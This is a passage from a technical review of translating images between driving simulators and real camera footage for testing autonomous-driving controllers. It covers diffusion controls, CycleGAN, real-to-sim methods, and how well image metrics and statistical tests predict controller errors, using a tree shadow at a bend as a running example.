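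A segmentation map is a label map like those pix2pix uses. It keeps the outline of the road but not shadows, and it keeps lane lines only if paint has its own class. Noguchi reports that SynDiff-AD, an earlier system that relied on segmentation maps, lost lane markers and broke up road markings.

Depth maps fix the shape of the road and the distance to every object, so they preserve bends well. They don't show lane lines or shadows, because these lie flat on the asphalt and don't change its distance from the camera.

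Only an edge map records the shadow. The Canny edge detector, which Noguchi uses, marks sharp changes in brightness, including the borders of both the shadow and the painted line. The map fixes the position of a border but not how sharp it is or what caused it. The translator can therefore soften an unnaturally hard shadow edge without moving it, which is close to what the test at the bend needs, but it can also turn that edge into a kerb, a crack or a second painted line. The map may miss soft shadows entirely, because the detector does not mark gradual changes.

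### When the controls disagree

Maps can conflict when a model uses several together. At the far end of a road, for example, a depth map shows a smooth surface while an edge map is full of lines from branches and poles. If the model follows both in the same place, it may distort the road or draw objects that are not there.

Noguchi's system chooses between edge, depth and segmentation information at each position in a 64 by 64 grid, where each position covers 8 by 8 pixels. A small network scores all three at every position, and the system uses only the highest-scoring one there. Noguchi trained the added parts on about 147,000 driving images, most of them real. The system was then tested on 3,048 real photographs from the Waymo Open Dataset, where it had to change the weather and the time of day while keeping the scene.

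To check the translation, Noguchi ran the same segmentation, depth, edge and object detectors on the original and the new image and compared the outputs. The table shows results for the system with and without the selection step, and for DGInStyle, an earlier model that follows only a segmentation map.

| | Segmentation overlap (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) | Edge error (lower is better) | Object score (higher is better) |
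|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGInStyle | 0.372 | 36.7 | 0.092 | 0.079 |
| AtteConDA without selection | 0.312 | 33.0 | 0.046 | 0.089 |
| AtteConDA with selection | 0.331 | 27.8 | 0.045 | 0.107 |

Selecting one map at each position improved all four scores, most clearly those for depth and objects, but slightly reduced realism and the match with the text prompt. DGInStyle, which follows only segmentation maps, did best on segmentation but had twice the edge error of the other two, so a translator apparently best preserves what its controls describe.

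Even the best system reached an object score of only 0.107, where a perfect score would be 1. Some of the loss must come from the task itself, since detectors find less in snow or at night. Another reason for caution is that Noguchi describes the object scores as rising steadily with training, but the score for the version without selection fell from 0.137 after 30,000 training steps to 0.089 after 60,000.

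A translated image can also score well on one measure and still show the wrong scene. When Noguchi trained the control branch from scratch instead of starting from an existing one, the edge error fell from 0.050 to 0.038. But in an example from that version, the car in front faces the other way, and the image adds buildings and traffic lights that are not in the original. Likewise, correct edges at the bend would not prove that the dark shape on the road is still a shadow.

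These experiments began with real photographs, so they do not show how well the system would handle simulator frames. Simulators have the advantage of exporting exact depth and segmentation, both of which Noguchi had to estimate. The maps still do not show which painted line belongs to which lane, as Noguchi acknowledges. And if the prompt asks for cloudy weather, the shadow should disappear even if the model follows the maps faithfully.

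### Learning the look of a particular camera

The controls above preserve the scene, but they don't make the output look as if the car's own camera took it. Engineers can address this by fine-tuning the diffusion model, which means training it further on photographs from that camera. The model then tends to reproduce the camera's colours, blur and grain, along with the look of the local asphalt. Fine-tuning doesn't keep the layout in place, so engineers combine it with one of the other controls. Like CycleGAN, a fine-tuned model may also drop hard shadows if most of its training photographs come from overcast days.

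Further training on driving images makes a visible difference. Without it, an existing model that Noguchi tested sometimes produced a distorted car and reflections that looked like science fiction. Training the control branch on driving images made the pictures more realistic up to 60,000 steps. By 90,000 steps, realism had declined slightly, but the road layout was still improving.

*ASTAD* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this training. It transfers the look of a single unlabelled photograph to a labelled simulator image. The main danger is that texture ends up on the wrong kind of object, so the method has to work out which parts of the photograph show road, trees and so on. It averages a pretrained network's features for each class in the simulator image, then assigns each patch of the photograph to the class it most resembles. During denoising, it refines these guesses and transfers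 texture only between strongly matching areas of the same class.

Without that filter, a photograph full of greenery left a moss-like texture on the shadowed part of the road. The same error could occur at the bend, because a dark patch of asphalt may resemble foliage more than it resembles sunlit road. The filter prevented the error in the example shown, but it relies on imperfect labels. Refinement raised the share of the photograph's pixels with the correct class from 69% to 79%.

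Even with correct labels, the method can weaken the shadow. For each class, it shifts the simulator image's features towards the average and spread of the same class in the photograph:

$$F_{aligned} = \sigma_{style}\left(\frac{F_c - \mu_{content}}{\sigma_{content}}\right) + \mu_{style}$$

F_c is the features of the simulator image, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation within the class. In a photograph of an evenly lit road, the road's standard deviation is small. If it is half that of the shadowed road at the bend in the simulator image, the formula halves every contrast within the road's features, including that between shadow and sunlight. The method then mixes the aligned features with the originals according to how much of each image the class covers. If both images contain the same amount of road, each version counts for half, and the contrast falls by a quarter. If the photograph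 contains three times as much road, the result is almost entirely the aligned version. An engineer testing a shadow should therefore choose a photograph of a road with a shadow on it.

Yao and colleagues tested the method by translating 5,000 frames from Grand Theft Auto V and training a segmentation network on them. The network's average overlap score was 0.275 when trained on the raw frames and 0.309 when trained on the translated ones. It was 0.224 with frames translated by Cross-Image Attention, another training-free method. These scores measure how useful the translated images are for training, so a modest gain is weak evidence that a particular shadow survived translation.

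### Translating many frames together

All these methods can translate a recorded run one frame at a time, but each frame then gets its own random noise. The asphalt may be smooth in one frame and patched in the next, and the shadow's edge may jump. The car's camera would never produce such a sequence, and a controller could react to the flicker instead of the shadow.

A video translator denoises a block of frames together, passing information between them, so a patch of asphalt can keep its texture as the car approaches it. The simulator supplies a depth map and a segmentation map for every frame. Nvidia's Cosmos-Transfer works this way. It takes videos of edges, depth and segmentation, and users can weight each one differently in different parts of the picture. At the bend, an engineer could rely mainly on edges for the road surface, where the line and the shadow are, and on depth for the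 trees.

A video model's output can be consistent over time and still be inaccurate. The model can turn the shadow into a strip of fresh tar and keep it there for the entire approach, which is harder to notice than flicker. Researchers check how well such a model follows its controls much as Noguchi did, by extracting edges, depth and segmentation from the output and comparing them with the input maps. This check misses errors that don't show up in those maps.

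Video translation suits translated replay, where every frame already exists. In a closed-loop run, a model that needs a hundred frames at once would have to wait for frames that the simulator cannot yet produce. A model that uses only earlier frames avoids this wait, but it has to translate frames as fast as the simulator produces them.

### How diffusion compares with CycleGAN

Engineers must retrain CycleGAN for each new simulator or camera. SDEdit can use a model already trained on photographs and needs no simulator frames for training. Adding controls requires more data, but far less if engineers start from an existing control branch. Noguchi used 147,000 images, starting from Uni-ControlNet, which was trained on 10 million.

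CycleGAN is much faster than diffusion models. It translates a frame in one pass through a network, whereas Ho and colleagues' sampler makes 1,000 passes and Noguchi's faster one makes 50. *InstructPix2Pix* reports about nine seconds per edit on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card, and Yao and colleagues' method takes 25 seconds on a high-end consumer card. A one-minute run at 20 frames per second has 1,200 frames, which would take about three hours with InstructPix2Pix and more than eight with Yao and colleagues' method. The GAN translator that Pasios and Nikolaidis sped up for CARLA would finish in about a minute and a half. The differences in hardware are too small to explain this gap. In *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) list the need for a lot of computing power among the common limitations in the 91 studies they reviewed.

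The methods also differ in how much their results vary. A trained CycleGAN generator always gives the same output for the same frame. A diffusion model starts from random noise, so it can produce many versions of the bend, with different asphalt and foliage and perhaps a different shadow. Meng and colleagues present this variety as an advantage, and it is one for making pictures. In a test, however, the verdict may depend on the random seed, the number that determines the noise.

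Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable on the same software and hardware, but it does not make that version of the bend more accurate than the others. If the program also uses the same noise for every frame, some of the invented texture can stay in place on the screen while the road moves beneath it. Engineers can learn more by running the test with several seeds. If the car leaves the road with only one seed out of ten, the cause may be a detail the translator added in that version. If it leaves the road with all ten, the cause is unlikely to be a detail found in only one version, although every version could still share the same mistake. Making this comparison with CycleGAN requires training it several times.

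## When does it help to translate real frames into simulator style?

Real-to-sim translation began as a way to run simulator-trained controllers on real vehicles. Images from a real car's camera are unfamiliar to such a controller, and translating them into simulator style lets engineers use it without retraining.

### VR-Goggles

Zhang, Tai and colleagues (2018), in *VR-Goggles for Robots*, give practical reasons for translating real frames into simulator style. Learning by trial and error in a simulator takes millions of images, and sim-to-real translation would have to process every one. Translating the real frames on the vehicle instead leaves training unchanged. A new site needs a new translator, trained on about 2,000 photographs, but the controller doesn't change.

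The translator is a CycleGAN with two extra losses. One is a semantic loss, which applies when the simulator exports labels. It penalises the translator if a segmentation network labels the translated image differently from the original photograph.

The shift loss keeps the output steady from frame to frame. A translation network usually shrinks the image internally by some factor K, often 4, and this ties its calculations to a fixed grid. If the scene moves by a multiple of K pixels, the output simply moves with it. If the scene moves by one pixel, the output can look quite different. Zhang and colleagues penalise that difference directly:

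$$\mathcal{L}_{shift}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{y,i,j}\left[\,\|S_{i,j}(F(y)) - F(S_{i,j}(y))\|_2^2\,\right]$$

F translates a photograph y from camera style to simulator style, and S shifts an image sideways by i pixels and vertically by j pixels, where i and j are drawn at random between 1 and K − 1. The loss is zero if translating and then shifting gives the same picture as shifting and then translating. It needs only single photographs, so nobody has to collect video or calculate how each pixel moved between frames.

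To make a measured comparison, the researchers used CARLA for both training and testing. They trained a driving network in three kinds of weather, tested it in hard rain, and translated the rainy frames into the training weather. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car reached its goal.

| Task | Training weather | Hard rain, no translation | Hard rain, CycleGAN | Hard rain, VR-Goggles |
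|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 97.3 | 64.0 | 96.0 | 100 |
| One turn | 85.3 | 36.0 | 61.3 | 76.0 |
| Longer route | 84.0 | 0 | 42.7 | 61.3 |
| Longer route with traffic | 74.7 | 0 | 34.7 | 56.0 |

These frames are all simulated, so the table shows how well the method handles a change of weather, which may be easier than translating camera images into simulator style. The tests on real robots were smaller. A wheeled robot that had learned in simulation to drive up to chairs never managed it in a real office without translation. It succeeded in 60% of runs with CycleGAN and in all runs with VR-Goggles, which ran at 13 frames per second on a small onboard computer. The researchers blame the failed CycleGAN runs on images that changed inconsistently from one frame to the next. Outdoors, they drove a vehicle along a street at night using a network trained on daytime scenes in the CARLA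 simulator, but they show only two example sequences and give no success rate.

### One standard style for every image

In *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018) trained a translator, RCAN, without any real photographs. Their controller guided a robot arm that picks objects out of a tray. At each step of a simulated run, they froze the scene and rendered it twice, once with random textures and lighting and once in a fixed, plain style they call canonical. RCAN learned from these exact pairs to turn any random version into the canonical one. The researchers hoped it would then work on real photographs, as if they were more random versions.

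The canonical style has uniform colours for the background, tray and arm, and a single light in a fixed place. RCAN therefore has to infer enough of the scene's geometry to redraw each shadow where that light would cast it. Redrawing shadows this way helps a robot arm, but it would spoil a test of how a controller handles the shadow at the bend, because RCAN would replace the real shadow with a standard one in a different place.

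With translated camera frames, the arm picked up unfamiliar objects in 70% of attempts. A controller trained only on canonical images and given raw camera frames succeeded in 21%, and controllers trained directly on the random images succeeded in 33 to 37%. All of them had succeeded at least 98% of the time in simulation. After 5,000 more training attempts on real robots, the success rate rose to 91% with translation and to 77 to 85% for the controllers trained on random images.

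Translation errors visibly affected behaviour. A good grasping controller tries again when its gripper comes up empty, but with RCAN the controller rarely did. James and colleagues explain that it could not distinguish a small artifact between the fingers in the translated image from a small object. The controller also received the original image, and they believe this is why the retries returned after training on real robots.

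### A car on a country road

The driving company Wayve applied the idea to a full-sized car. In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, Bewley, Rigley and colleagues trained a translator and a steering network together. One encoder compresses simulator frames and another compresses photographs, both into the same kind of internal code. Each style also has a decoder that turns the code back into a picture, so the system translates an image by decoding it in the other style. The steering network takes the code directly as input and learns only from simulator labels.

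On a private 250-metre lane, at 10 km/h and with no other traffic, the car drove 3 km without the safety driver stepping in. The simpler methods did much worse over a single lap:

| Method | Metres per intervention |
|---|---|
| Hold the wheel straight | 23 |
| Simulator-trained network, raw camera frames | 9 |
| Simulator-trained network, camera frames translated to simulator style | 10 |
| Network trained on realistic translations of simulator frames | 28 |

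The third row matters most for testing because it pairs a finished controller with a separately trained translator, which is what an engineer investigating the failure at the bend would have. In that row, translation gained one metre. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the separate training was part of the problem. When they stopped steering errors from influencing the translator in their own system, the system's error on real recordings rose by about half.

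They also drove on side streets in Cambridge, where the car usually stayed in its lane when the translation was right, but not otherwise. When the translator turned a parked car into footpath, the safety driver had to intervene. In an example from the opposite direction, a simulated frame showed the car almost off the road, but the realistic version looked more like the ordinary driving in the real photographs. A translator that regularly does this could hide the position errors that a tester wants to see.

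### Why this direction can be easier

A photograph of asphalt contains grain, stains and patches, while a simulator may draw the surface in one flat texture. A translator can drop this detail when converting the photograph to simulator style, but it has to invent detail when converting the other way, and many patterns would look equally real. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Real-to-Virtual Domain Unification for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, argue that each real image has an almost unique simulator counterpart, so their translator uses no random input.

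They add an argument from information theory. A driving network should keep as little of its input as possible while still predicting the right command. If X is the photograph, Y the correct command and T what the network keeps, training should reduce

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where I measures the information two things share and β sets the balance between them. Before the network has compressed anything, T is the whole input. Starting from the translated image F(X) instead of X lowers the value by H(X) − H(F(X)), the amount of information that translation has removed. This holds only if F(X) still contains everything in X that bears on the correct command. Yang and colleagues point out that an adversarial loss alone does not guarantee this, so they train the translator and the steering network together, and a wrong steering angle counts against both.

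Despite its name, *Sim2Real Diffusion* (Samak, Samak and colleagues, 2025) translates real camera frames into simulator style while the vehicle drives. To compare the two directions of translation, the researchers ran the same diffusion model both ways on frames from a small indoor car and its simulated copy.

| | Real to simulator | Simulator to real |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between input and output (higher is better) | 0.840 | 0.777 |
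| LPIPS, visual difference between input and output (lower is better) | 0.252 | 0.601 |
| Distance from the target style (lower is better) | 0.00054 | 0.00041 |

The researchers conclude that real-to-sim translation preserves the scene better, and the first two rows support this. But a translator also scores better in both rows if it changes the image less, so some of real-to-sim's apparent advantage may come from making smaller changes. The distance between the two styles was 0.00068 before translation, and real-to-sim closed about 20% of it, compared with about 39% for sim-to-real.

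Their driving results are more persuasive. With the finished diffusion system translating its camera frames, an outdoor vehicle with a simulator-trained controller succeeded in nine of ten runs, compared with seven using CycleGAN and six for a controller trained on randomised simulator images. On the small indoor car, diffusion and CycleGAN each succeeded nine times. The diffusion system needs only five to ten simulator images to learn a new style, but it was again slower than CycleGAN, running six to seven denoising steps per second on the vehicles' hardware. The researchers recommend it for slow vehicles.

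### What translation throws away

Yang and colleagues give the shadow of trees on the road as an example of detail that a driving network can do without, since a human driver ignores it. Removing the shadow makes sense if the aim is to drive well, because the correct steering angle at a bend is the same with or without it. By their measure, a perfect translator would remove it. But a tester who wants to know whether the controller wrongly responds to the shadow can't find out from a frame translated this way.

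Glare carries the same risk. Samak and colleagues report that their translator weakens reflections and glare, and they count this as successful adaptation. But a low sun on a wet road might hide the lane line from a real camera. If the simulator never renders glare, the translator may return a dry road with a clear line, and the controller will steer well on it. An engineer who tests only on translated frames would then overestimate how well the controller handles the camera's own images.

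Translating real frames into simulator style removes detail, but the translator must also add a line to return a clear one. The indoor car's real track was made of black cloth, and the translator added lane markings because the simulated track had them. An earlier version of the system, run for 30 denoising steps, added a basketball hoop and players.

A translation artifact that sends the car off the road is a false alarm if engineers use the translator only for testing, but a genuine failure if the translator will also run on the finished vehicle, because it is then part of the controller under test.

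### Finding the nearest simulator frame

A real frame rarely comes with measurements. The simulator, by contrast, has recorded the car's position, the curve of the road and the correct steering angle for every frame it rendered. If an engineer translates a real frame into simulator style and finds the stored frame most like it, that frame's labels give an estimate for the real one. Translating first prevents the search from matching on colour and grain. It can be written as

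$$s^* = \arg\min_s \|\varphi(F(y)) - \varphi(s)\|$$

where s runs over the stored simulator frames and φ is a pretrained network that reduces an image to a list of features. (Stocco and colleagues' position estimator, which learned from translated simulator frames, supplies one such label without a search.)

At the bend, the nearest frame might show the car 0.3 m right of the lane centre and 12 m before the shadow. The engineer can restart the simulator from that position and see whether the car leaves the road. The spacing of the stored frames limits the precision of the estimate. If they are 0.2 m apart across the lane, even a perfect match may be 0.1 m out.

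The search always returns a frame, even when the match is poor, so the engineer needs a maximum distance beyond which to reject it. The engineer could choose this threshold using a few real frames whose positions were measured by hand. Even a close match can mislead if the translator has erased a shadow from the real frame, because the search will then find a frame from a run without that shadow.

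### The appearance swap

An engineer can test whether appearance alone changes the controller's commands by running the controller on the recorded frames of a real drive and on copies translated into simulator style. The road, the car's path and the timing are the same in both, so any difference in steering comes from the translation.

For the bend, the engineer needs a real left-hand bend with a tree's shadow across the line. A second recording without the shadow shows how the controller steers when nothing is wrong. A sunny hour when the shadow falls elsewhere is better than an overcast day, which changes all the light in the scene. The engineer then compares frames taken at the same point on the road and in the same position within the lane. Suppose the average steering angles to the left are as follows:

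| | Without shadow | With shadow | Effect of shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera frames | 8.0° | 7.8° | −0.2° |
| Simulator-style frames | 7.9° | 5.4° | −2.5° |

Here the controller handles both styles well until the shadow appears, and then fails only in simulator style. This supports the suspicion that the simulated failure is a false alarm. The engineer should still check the restyled frames, because the translator may have turned the shadow's edge into a second painted line.

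If the shadow adds about 2.5° of error in both rows, the controller misreads a real shadow in a real photograph, and the failure needs fixing regardless of the simulator's graphics.

If only the camera frames show an effect, the translator most likely removed or softened the shadow, because this controller has already failed on a shadow that the simulator drew. The translator may also have done this if neither row shows an effect, but the real shadow may instead cross the line at a different angle from the simulated one. In that case, the camera frames would still show that the controller copes with this particular shadow.

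Whether translation helps can also depend on which of the simulator's weathers the frames are translated into. In *Visual-based Autonomous Driving Deployment from a Stochastic and Uncertainty-aware Perspective*, Tai, Yun and colleagues (2019) translated each rainy CARLA frame into three training weathers and used the command their network was most certain about. With traffic on the road, the car reached its goal in 60% of runs, against 44% when CycleGAN translated into one weather at a time. In one turn, the network steered so little on the clear-sunset version that the car could have hit the one in front, but it gave a safer command on another version of the same frame. An engineer should therefore translate the drive into several of the simulator's weathers before blaming simulator style in general.

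### Which images the controller learned from

A controller trained in simulation is unfamiliar with real camera frames, so it may steer badly on them all along the road, as the simulator-trained network did on Wayve's lane. The shadow's effect is then hard to pick out. If the controller's steering improves everywhere after restyling, the engineer has found a general weakness with real images but learned little about the shadow.

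A controller trained on real photographs can steer badly on simulator-style images. Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, ran such a controller in a simulated copy of their miniature track, where it strayed 28.0 cm from the route on average. When they translated the simulator's frames into camera style, the error fell to 13.1 cm, so more than half of it came from the look of the images. In an appearance swap, this controller could steer badly on every simulator-style frame, including those without a shadow. The first column of the table would show this, with perhaps 8.0° on camera frames and 4.0° on restyled ones. A further drop when the shadow appears might then mean only that a controller already steering badly has got worse. For a controller like this, sim-to-real translation of the failed run is usually the better test,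 because it presents the shadow in the style the controller was trained on.

Restyling also doesn't change the camera's field of view. When Couto and colleagues widened the lens from 58° to 120° on the same simulated track, the average error fell from 35.6 to 3.3 cm. If the simulated camera at the bend has a wider view than the real one, a simulator-trained controller may steer badly on restyled frames simply because they show less of the road.

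## Do controllers react to translated frames as they do to real ones, and can image metrics tell?

An engineer who translates the failed run at the bend assumes that the controller will react to the translated frames much as it would to photographs. To check this, the engineer needs real photographs paired with simulator frames of the same scenes, and can then run a network on the photographs and the translated frames. If the network makes similar errors on both, the assumption is reasonable for that network and that translator. Because such pairs are rare, engineers would also like a score, calculated from the images alone, that predicts how the controller will react.

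Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, tested whether controllers react to translated frames as they do to real ones, and whether image metrics can show this. They trained pix2pix and CycleGAN and saved each at three stages of training, which gave them six translators for each of two driving tasks.

### Photographs beside translated frames

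The first task was vehicle detection with YOLOv3, which finds objects and draws boxes around them in a single pass over the image. The photographs came from KITTI, a collection of German street recordings, and the simulator frames came from a virtual copy of the same drives. The second task was lane keeping with DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that maps camera images directly to steering commands. Here the researchers used 197 pairs of real and simulated frames that they had aligned by hand. They compared each network's behaviour on three measures, including the size of its prediction errors.

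For detection, only the most-trained CycleGAN gave prediction errors that were statistically indistinguishable from those on real images. For lane keeping, CycleGAN did so at its second and third stages, and pix2pix at its second. A translator can therefore be good enough for one task but not another. This is probably because a lane-keeping network depends on large shapes, whereas a detector must also find distant cars that cover only a few pixels and are easy to smear.

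More training did not always help, since pix2pix passed at its second stage but not at its third. Pix2pix also did no better than CycleGAN, which is surprising because it was well ahead when Zhu and colleagues compared the two on street photographs and label maps. Those pairs matched exactly, whereas real and simulated driving frames never line up perfectly, and pix2pix may have learned errors from the misalignment.

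"Indistinguishable" has a narrow meaning here. For lane keeping, the researchers used a paired t-test, which takes the difference between the error on each translated frame and the error on its photograph, then checks whether the average difference is far from zero:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here d̄ is the average difference, s_d is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of pairs. With 197 pairs, the usual threshold for significance is a t of about ±2. The test then detects an average shift of about 0.14° if the standard deviation is 1°, but only one of about 0.7° or more if it is 5°. A translator whose effect on steering varies widely between frames can therefore pass with a larger average shift than one whose effect varies little.

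### What the image metrics measure

Researchers have often chosen translators by eye. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) saved a copy of CycleGAN after every five passes through the training data and kept the one whose pictures looked best. It called measuring the quality of CycleGAN's output a major challenge and took the lane-keeping network's ability to drive on the translated frames as indirect evidence of quality. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) chose Pix2PixHD, a high-resolution version of pix2pix, because its images had higher fidelity than CycleGAN's. Couto and colleagues instead chose the translator with which their controller stayed closest to its route.

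Several metrics offer a number in place of a visual judgement. For FID, a pretrained network reduces every image to a list of features, usually 2,048 numbers. The score compares the average and the spread of those numbers in the two collections of images:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_t\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts r and t stand for the real and translated collections, μ is the average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A collection of 197 images is too small to properly estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 features, and FID tends to be too high on small collections.

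The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) starts from the same features but copes better with small collections. It measures the similarity k of pairs of images:

$$\text{KID} = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t,t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,t)]$$

Here r and r′ are photographs, and t and t′ are translated frames. KID is close to zero if a photograph resembles a translated frame about as much as images within each collection resemble one another. The two metrics don't require matching pairs, but they can't assess a single frame. If the translator erased the shadow from 60 of 5,000 frames, both values would barely change.

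Other metrics compare two individual images. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the average squared difference between their pixels, or MSE. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it is

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

A higher PSNR means a closer match. Erasing the earlier example's shadow, which covers 1% of the frame, gives an MSE of 0.0016 and a PSNR of 28 decibels. Brightening the whole frame by 0.04, which a viewer might not notice, gives the same PSNR.

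The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, then averages the results over the image. For windows a and b at the same place in the two images,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

where μ is now the average brightness within a window, σ² the variance, σ_ab the covariance between the two windows, and c_1 and c_2 small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. SSIM notices lost structure better than PSNR does, but the averaging causes a similar problem. If every window on the shadow scored 0 and the rest of the frame matched perfectly, the total would still be about 0.99.

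A perceptual loss, such as the LPIPS loss that Richter and colleagues used, is less sensitive than PSNR to small shifts in position, but it also gives the shadow no special weight.

A segmentation score measures how closely the label maps of the two images agree, as in Noguchi's checks. Lambertenghi and Stocco also used a version called OC-TSS, which compares only one class that matters for the task, such as road for lane keeping. They calculate it as a difference, so a lower value means a closer match. OC-TSS rises if the translator moves the edge of the road, but not if it changes the colour of the sky and leaves the road's labels the same. Like the label loss in GANtruth, though, OC-TSS cannot detect an erased shadow.

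The researchers had a matching photograph for every simulator frame. An engineer investigating the bend has none, so metrics for individual images can only compare the translated frame with the original simulator frame. This again favours translators that change little.

### How well the metrics predict errors

The correlations that Lambertenghi and Stocco report between the metrics and the networks' behaviour are mostly modest. A correlation (r) of 1 means that behaviour followed the metric perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation. The last two columns give the share of the variation in error that a linear relation would account for (r²) and the chance that the metric ranks two cases in the right order, which is ½ + arcsin(r)/π if the metric and the error both have roughly bell-shaped distributions.

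| Metric and task | Correlation r | Variation accounted for | Chance of a correct pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, vehicle detection | 0.24 | 6% | 58% |
| FID, lane keeping | 0.64 | 41% | 72% |
| OC-TSS, vehicle detection | 0.15 to 0.57 | 2 to 32% | 55 to 69% |
| OC-TSS, lane keeping | 0.31 to 0.44 | 10 to 19% | 60 to 65% |

Even at the best figure here, an engineer would make the worse choice in more than a quarter of comparisons, compared with half when choosing at random.

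The 0.64 correlation between FID and lane-keeping error is also the least certain. FID gives one value for a whole collection of images, so each translator contributes a single point, and the correlation apparently rests on only six. With six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.64 runs from about −0.36 to 0.96. Six translators are too few to show whether FID predicts lane-keeping error very well or not at all. The same is true of KID.

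OC-TSS can give a value for every pair of images. With 197 pairs from one translator, a correlation of 0.31 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.43, which excludes zero. Neighbouring frames in a recording look alike, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider. The relation is weak but probably real. Correlations between averages often come out higher because averaging over a collection removes the random variation between frames, so the table does not show that FID beats OC-TSS at lane keeping.

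Lambertenghi and Stocco conclude that existing metrics do not consistently match the networks' behaviour. They recommend choosing between translators with metrics adapted to the task, which gave stronger correlations. OC-TSS is a reasonable way to rule out a translator that bends the road, but its correlations are too low for it to replace running the controller itself. Researchers also use segmentation to reject bad frames while the car is driving.

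### Translating the photographs instead

Instead of searching for simulator frames that match photographs, engineers can translate the photographs into simulator-style images. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) did this in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* when they repeated Ul Haq and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated images. The earlier study had paired sequences by similar steering, so the images in a pair could look quite different. In one example, a shadow hid the right-hand lane line in the simulated frame but not in the photograph. Pairing by steering may also have accounted for some of the agreement the study found.

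For the new study, the researchers drove a small car by hand round an 11-metre track printed on a mat. They recorded 7,906 photographs in 31 sequences, logging the driver's steering angle for each photograph, and used CycleGAN to turn every photograph into a simulator-style frame. Each translated frame therefore had a known original with the same correct steering angle. They tested two of the networks from the earlier study, Autumn and Chauffeur, training one version of each on simulator images and another on photographs.

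The error for a sequence was the mean absolute error,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - f(x_i)|$$

where y_i is the driver's angle for frame i and f(x_i) is the network's. The steering scale runs to 1 at full lock, and the researchers treated a difference in MAE below 0.1 as tolerable.

| Network and training images | Average difference in MAE | Sequences with a difference below 0.1 | Sequences with a negligible effect size |
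|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulator | 0.01 | 68% | 71% |
| Chauffeur, simulator | 0.02 | 100% | 87% |
| Autumn, photographs | 0.06 | 39% | 39% |
| Chauffeur, photographs | 0.02 | 90% | 94% |

Effect size measures how far apart two sets of errors are relative to their spread. Across 124 comparisons, it was negligible in 90, small in 33 and medium in one. When the researchers used the original study's matching method, the effect size was large for Autumn in 30 of 31 sequences. This is good evidence that closely matching the content makes the errors on the two kinds of image much more similar.

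Stocco and colleagues state the result more strongly. They report negligible differences in 84% and 68% of sequences for Autumn and Chauffeur trained on simulator images, and in 55% and 77% for the versions trained on photographs. But these percentages count the sequences in which a statistical test found no significant difference. In 54 of those 88 cases, the test fell short of the researchers' target of an 80% chance of detecting a difference, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that there was no difference.

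Autumn trained on photographs is the least reassuring case, because its error changed by at least 0.1 in most sequences even though the average difference was only 0.06. When Autumn was trained on simulator images, its error changed by at least 0.1 in nearly a third of sequences. Those changes alone would put the average above 0.03 if every change were counted as positive. The reported average is 0.01, so increases in some sequences presumably cancelled decreases in others.

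### Equal averages, different failures

The same cancellation can happen from frame to frame, and there it matters more to someone investigating a particular failure. Suppose the engineer has photographs of a real bend and translated simulator frames of the same views, and counts a steering error above 2.5° as a failure. The controller's errors are as follows:

| View | Error on photograph | Error on translated frame |
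|---|---|---|
| Straight road in sunlight | 0.5° | 0.5° |
| Start of the bend | 0.5° | 0.5° |
| Shadow across the lane line | 4.0° | 0.5° |
| End of the bend | 0.5° | 0.5° |
| Straight road with patched asphalt | 0.5° | 4.0° |
| Average | 1.2° | 1.2° |

The averages are equal, and so are the numbers of failures, but the translator has removed the failure at the shadow and created another on the patched asphalt. In the paired t-test, the differences of −3.5° and +3.5° cancel out. The Mann–Whitney test, which Stocco and colleagues used, ranks all the errors together and ignores which frame belongs to which photograph, so it compares two identical sets of numbers.

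The average of the absolute differences in the table is 1.4°, which does reveal the change. But this average can still miss a change if the engineer calculates it from absolute errors instead of signed ones. A controller that steers 3° too far left on the photograph and 3° too far right on the translated frame has the same absolute error both times, so the difference is zero, even though the car would leave the road on opposite sides.

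*A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) compares the statistical distributions of performance on real and simulated images. Engineers using this method don't have to reconstruct and align scenes, but they can't tell from the distributions whether a detector missed the same object in both. *Instance Performance Difference* (Chen and Negrut, 2024) compares individual objects instead. It pairs each rock in a real picture of lunar terrain with its counterpart in a synthetic picture and measures how similarly a detector performs on the two.

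Averaging over a whole run can also hide a failure. In a second experiment, which involved no translation, Stocco and colleagues made each network leave the simulated track in 18 runs by adding disturbances such as fog or blur to its images. The average error over the full lap exceeded the threshold in only seven of these runs for Autumn and nine for Chauffeur. When the researchers averaged over the last three seconds before the car left the track, the error exceeded the threshold in 16 runs for Autumn and all 18 for Chauffeur. They had also improved the reference angles by taking each from the training frame most similar by SSIM, so the shorter window may not account for all of the gain. For the bend, the comparison should still concentrate on the frames in which the shadow is visible and the car begins to drift.

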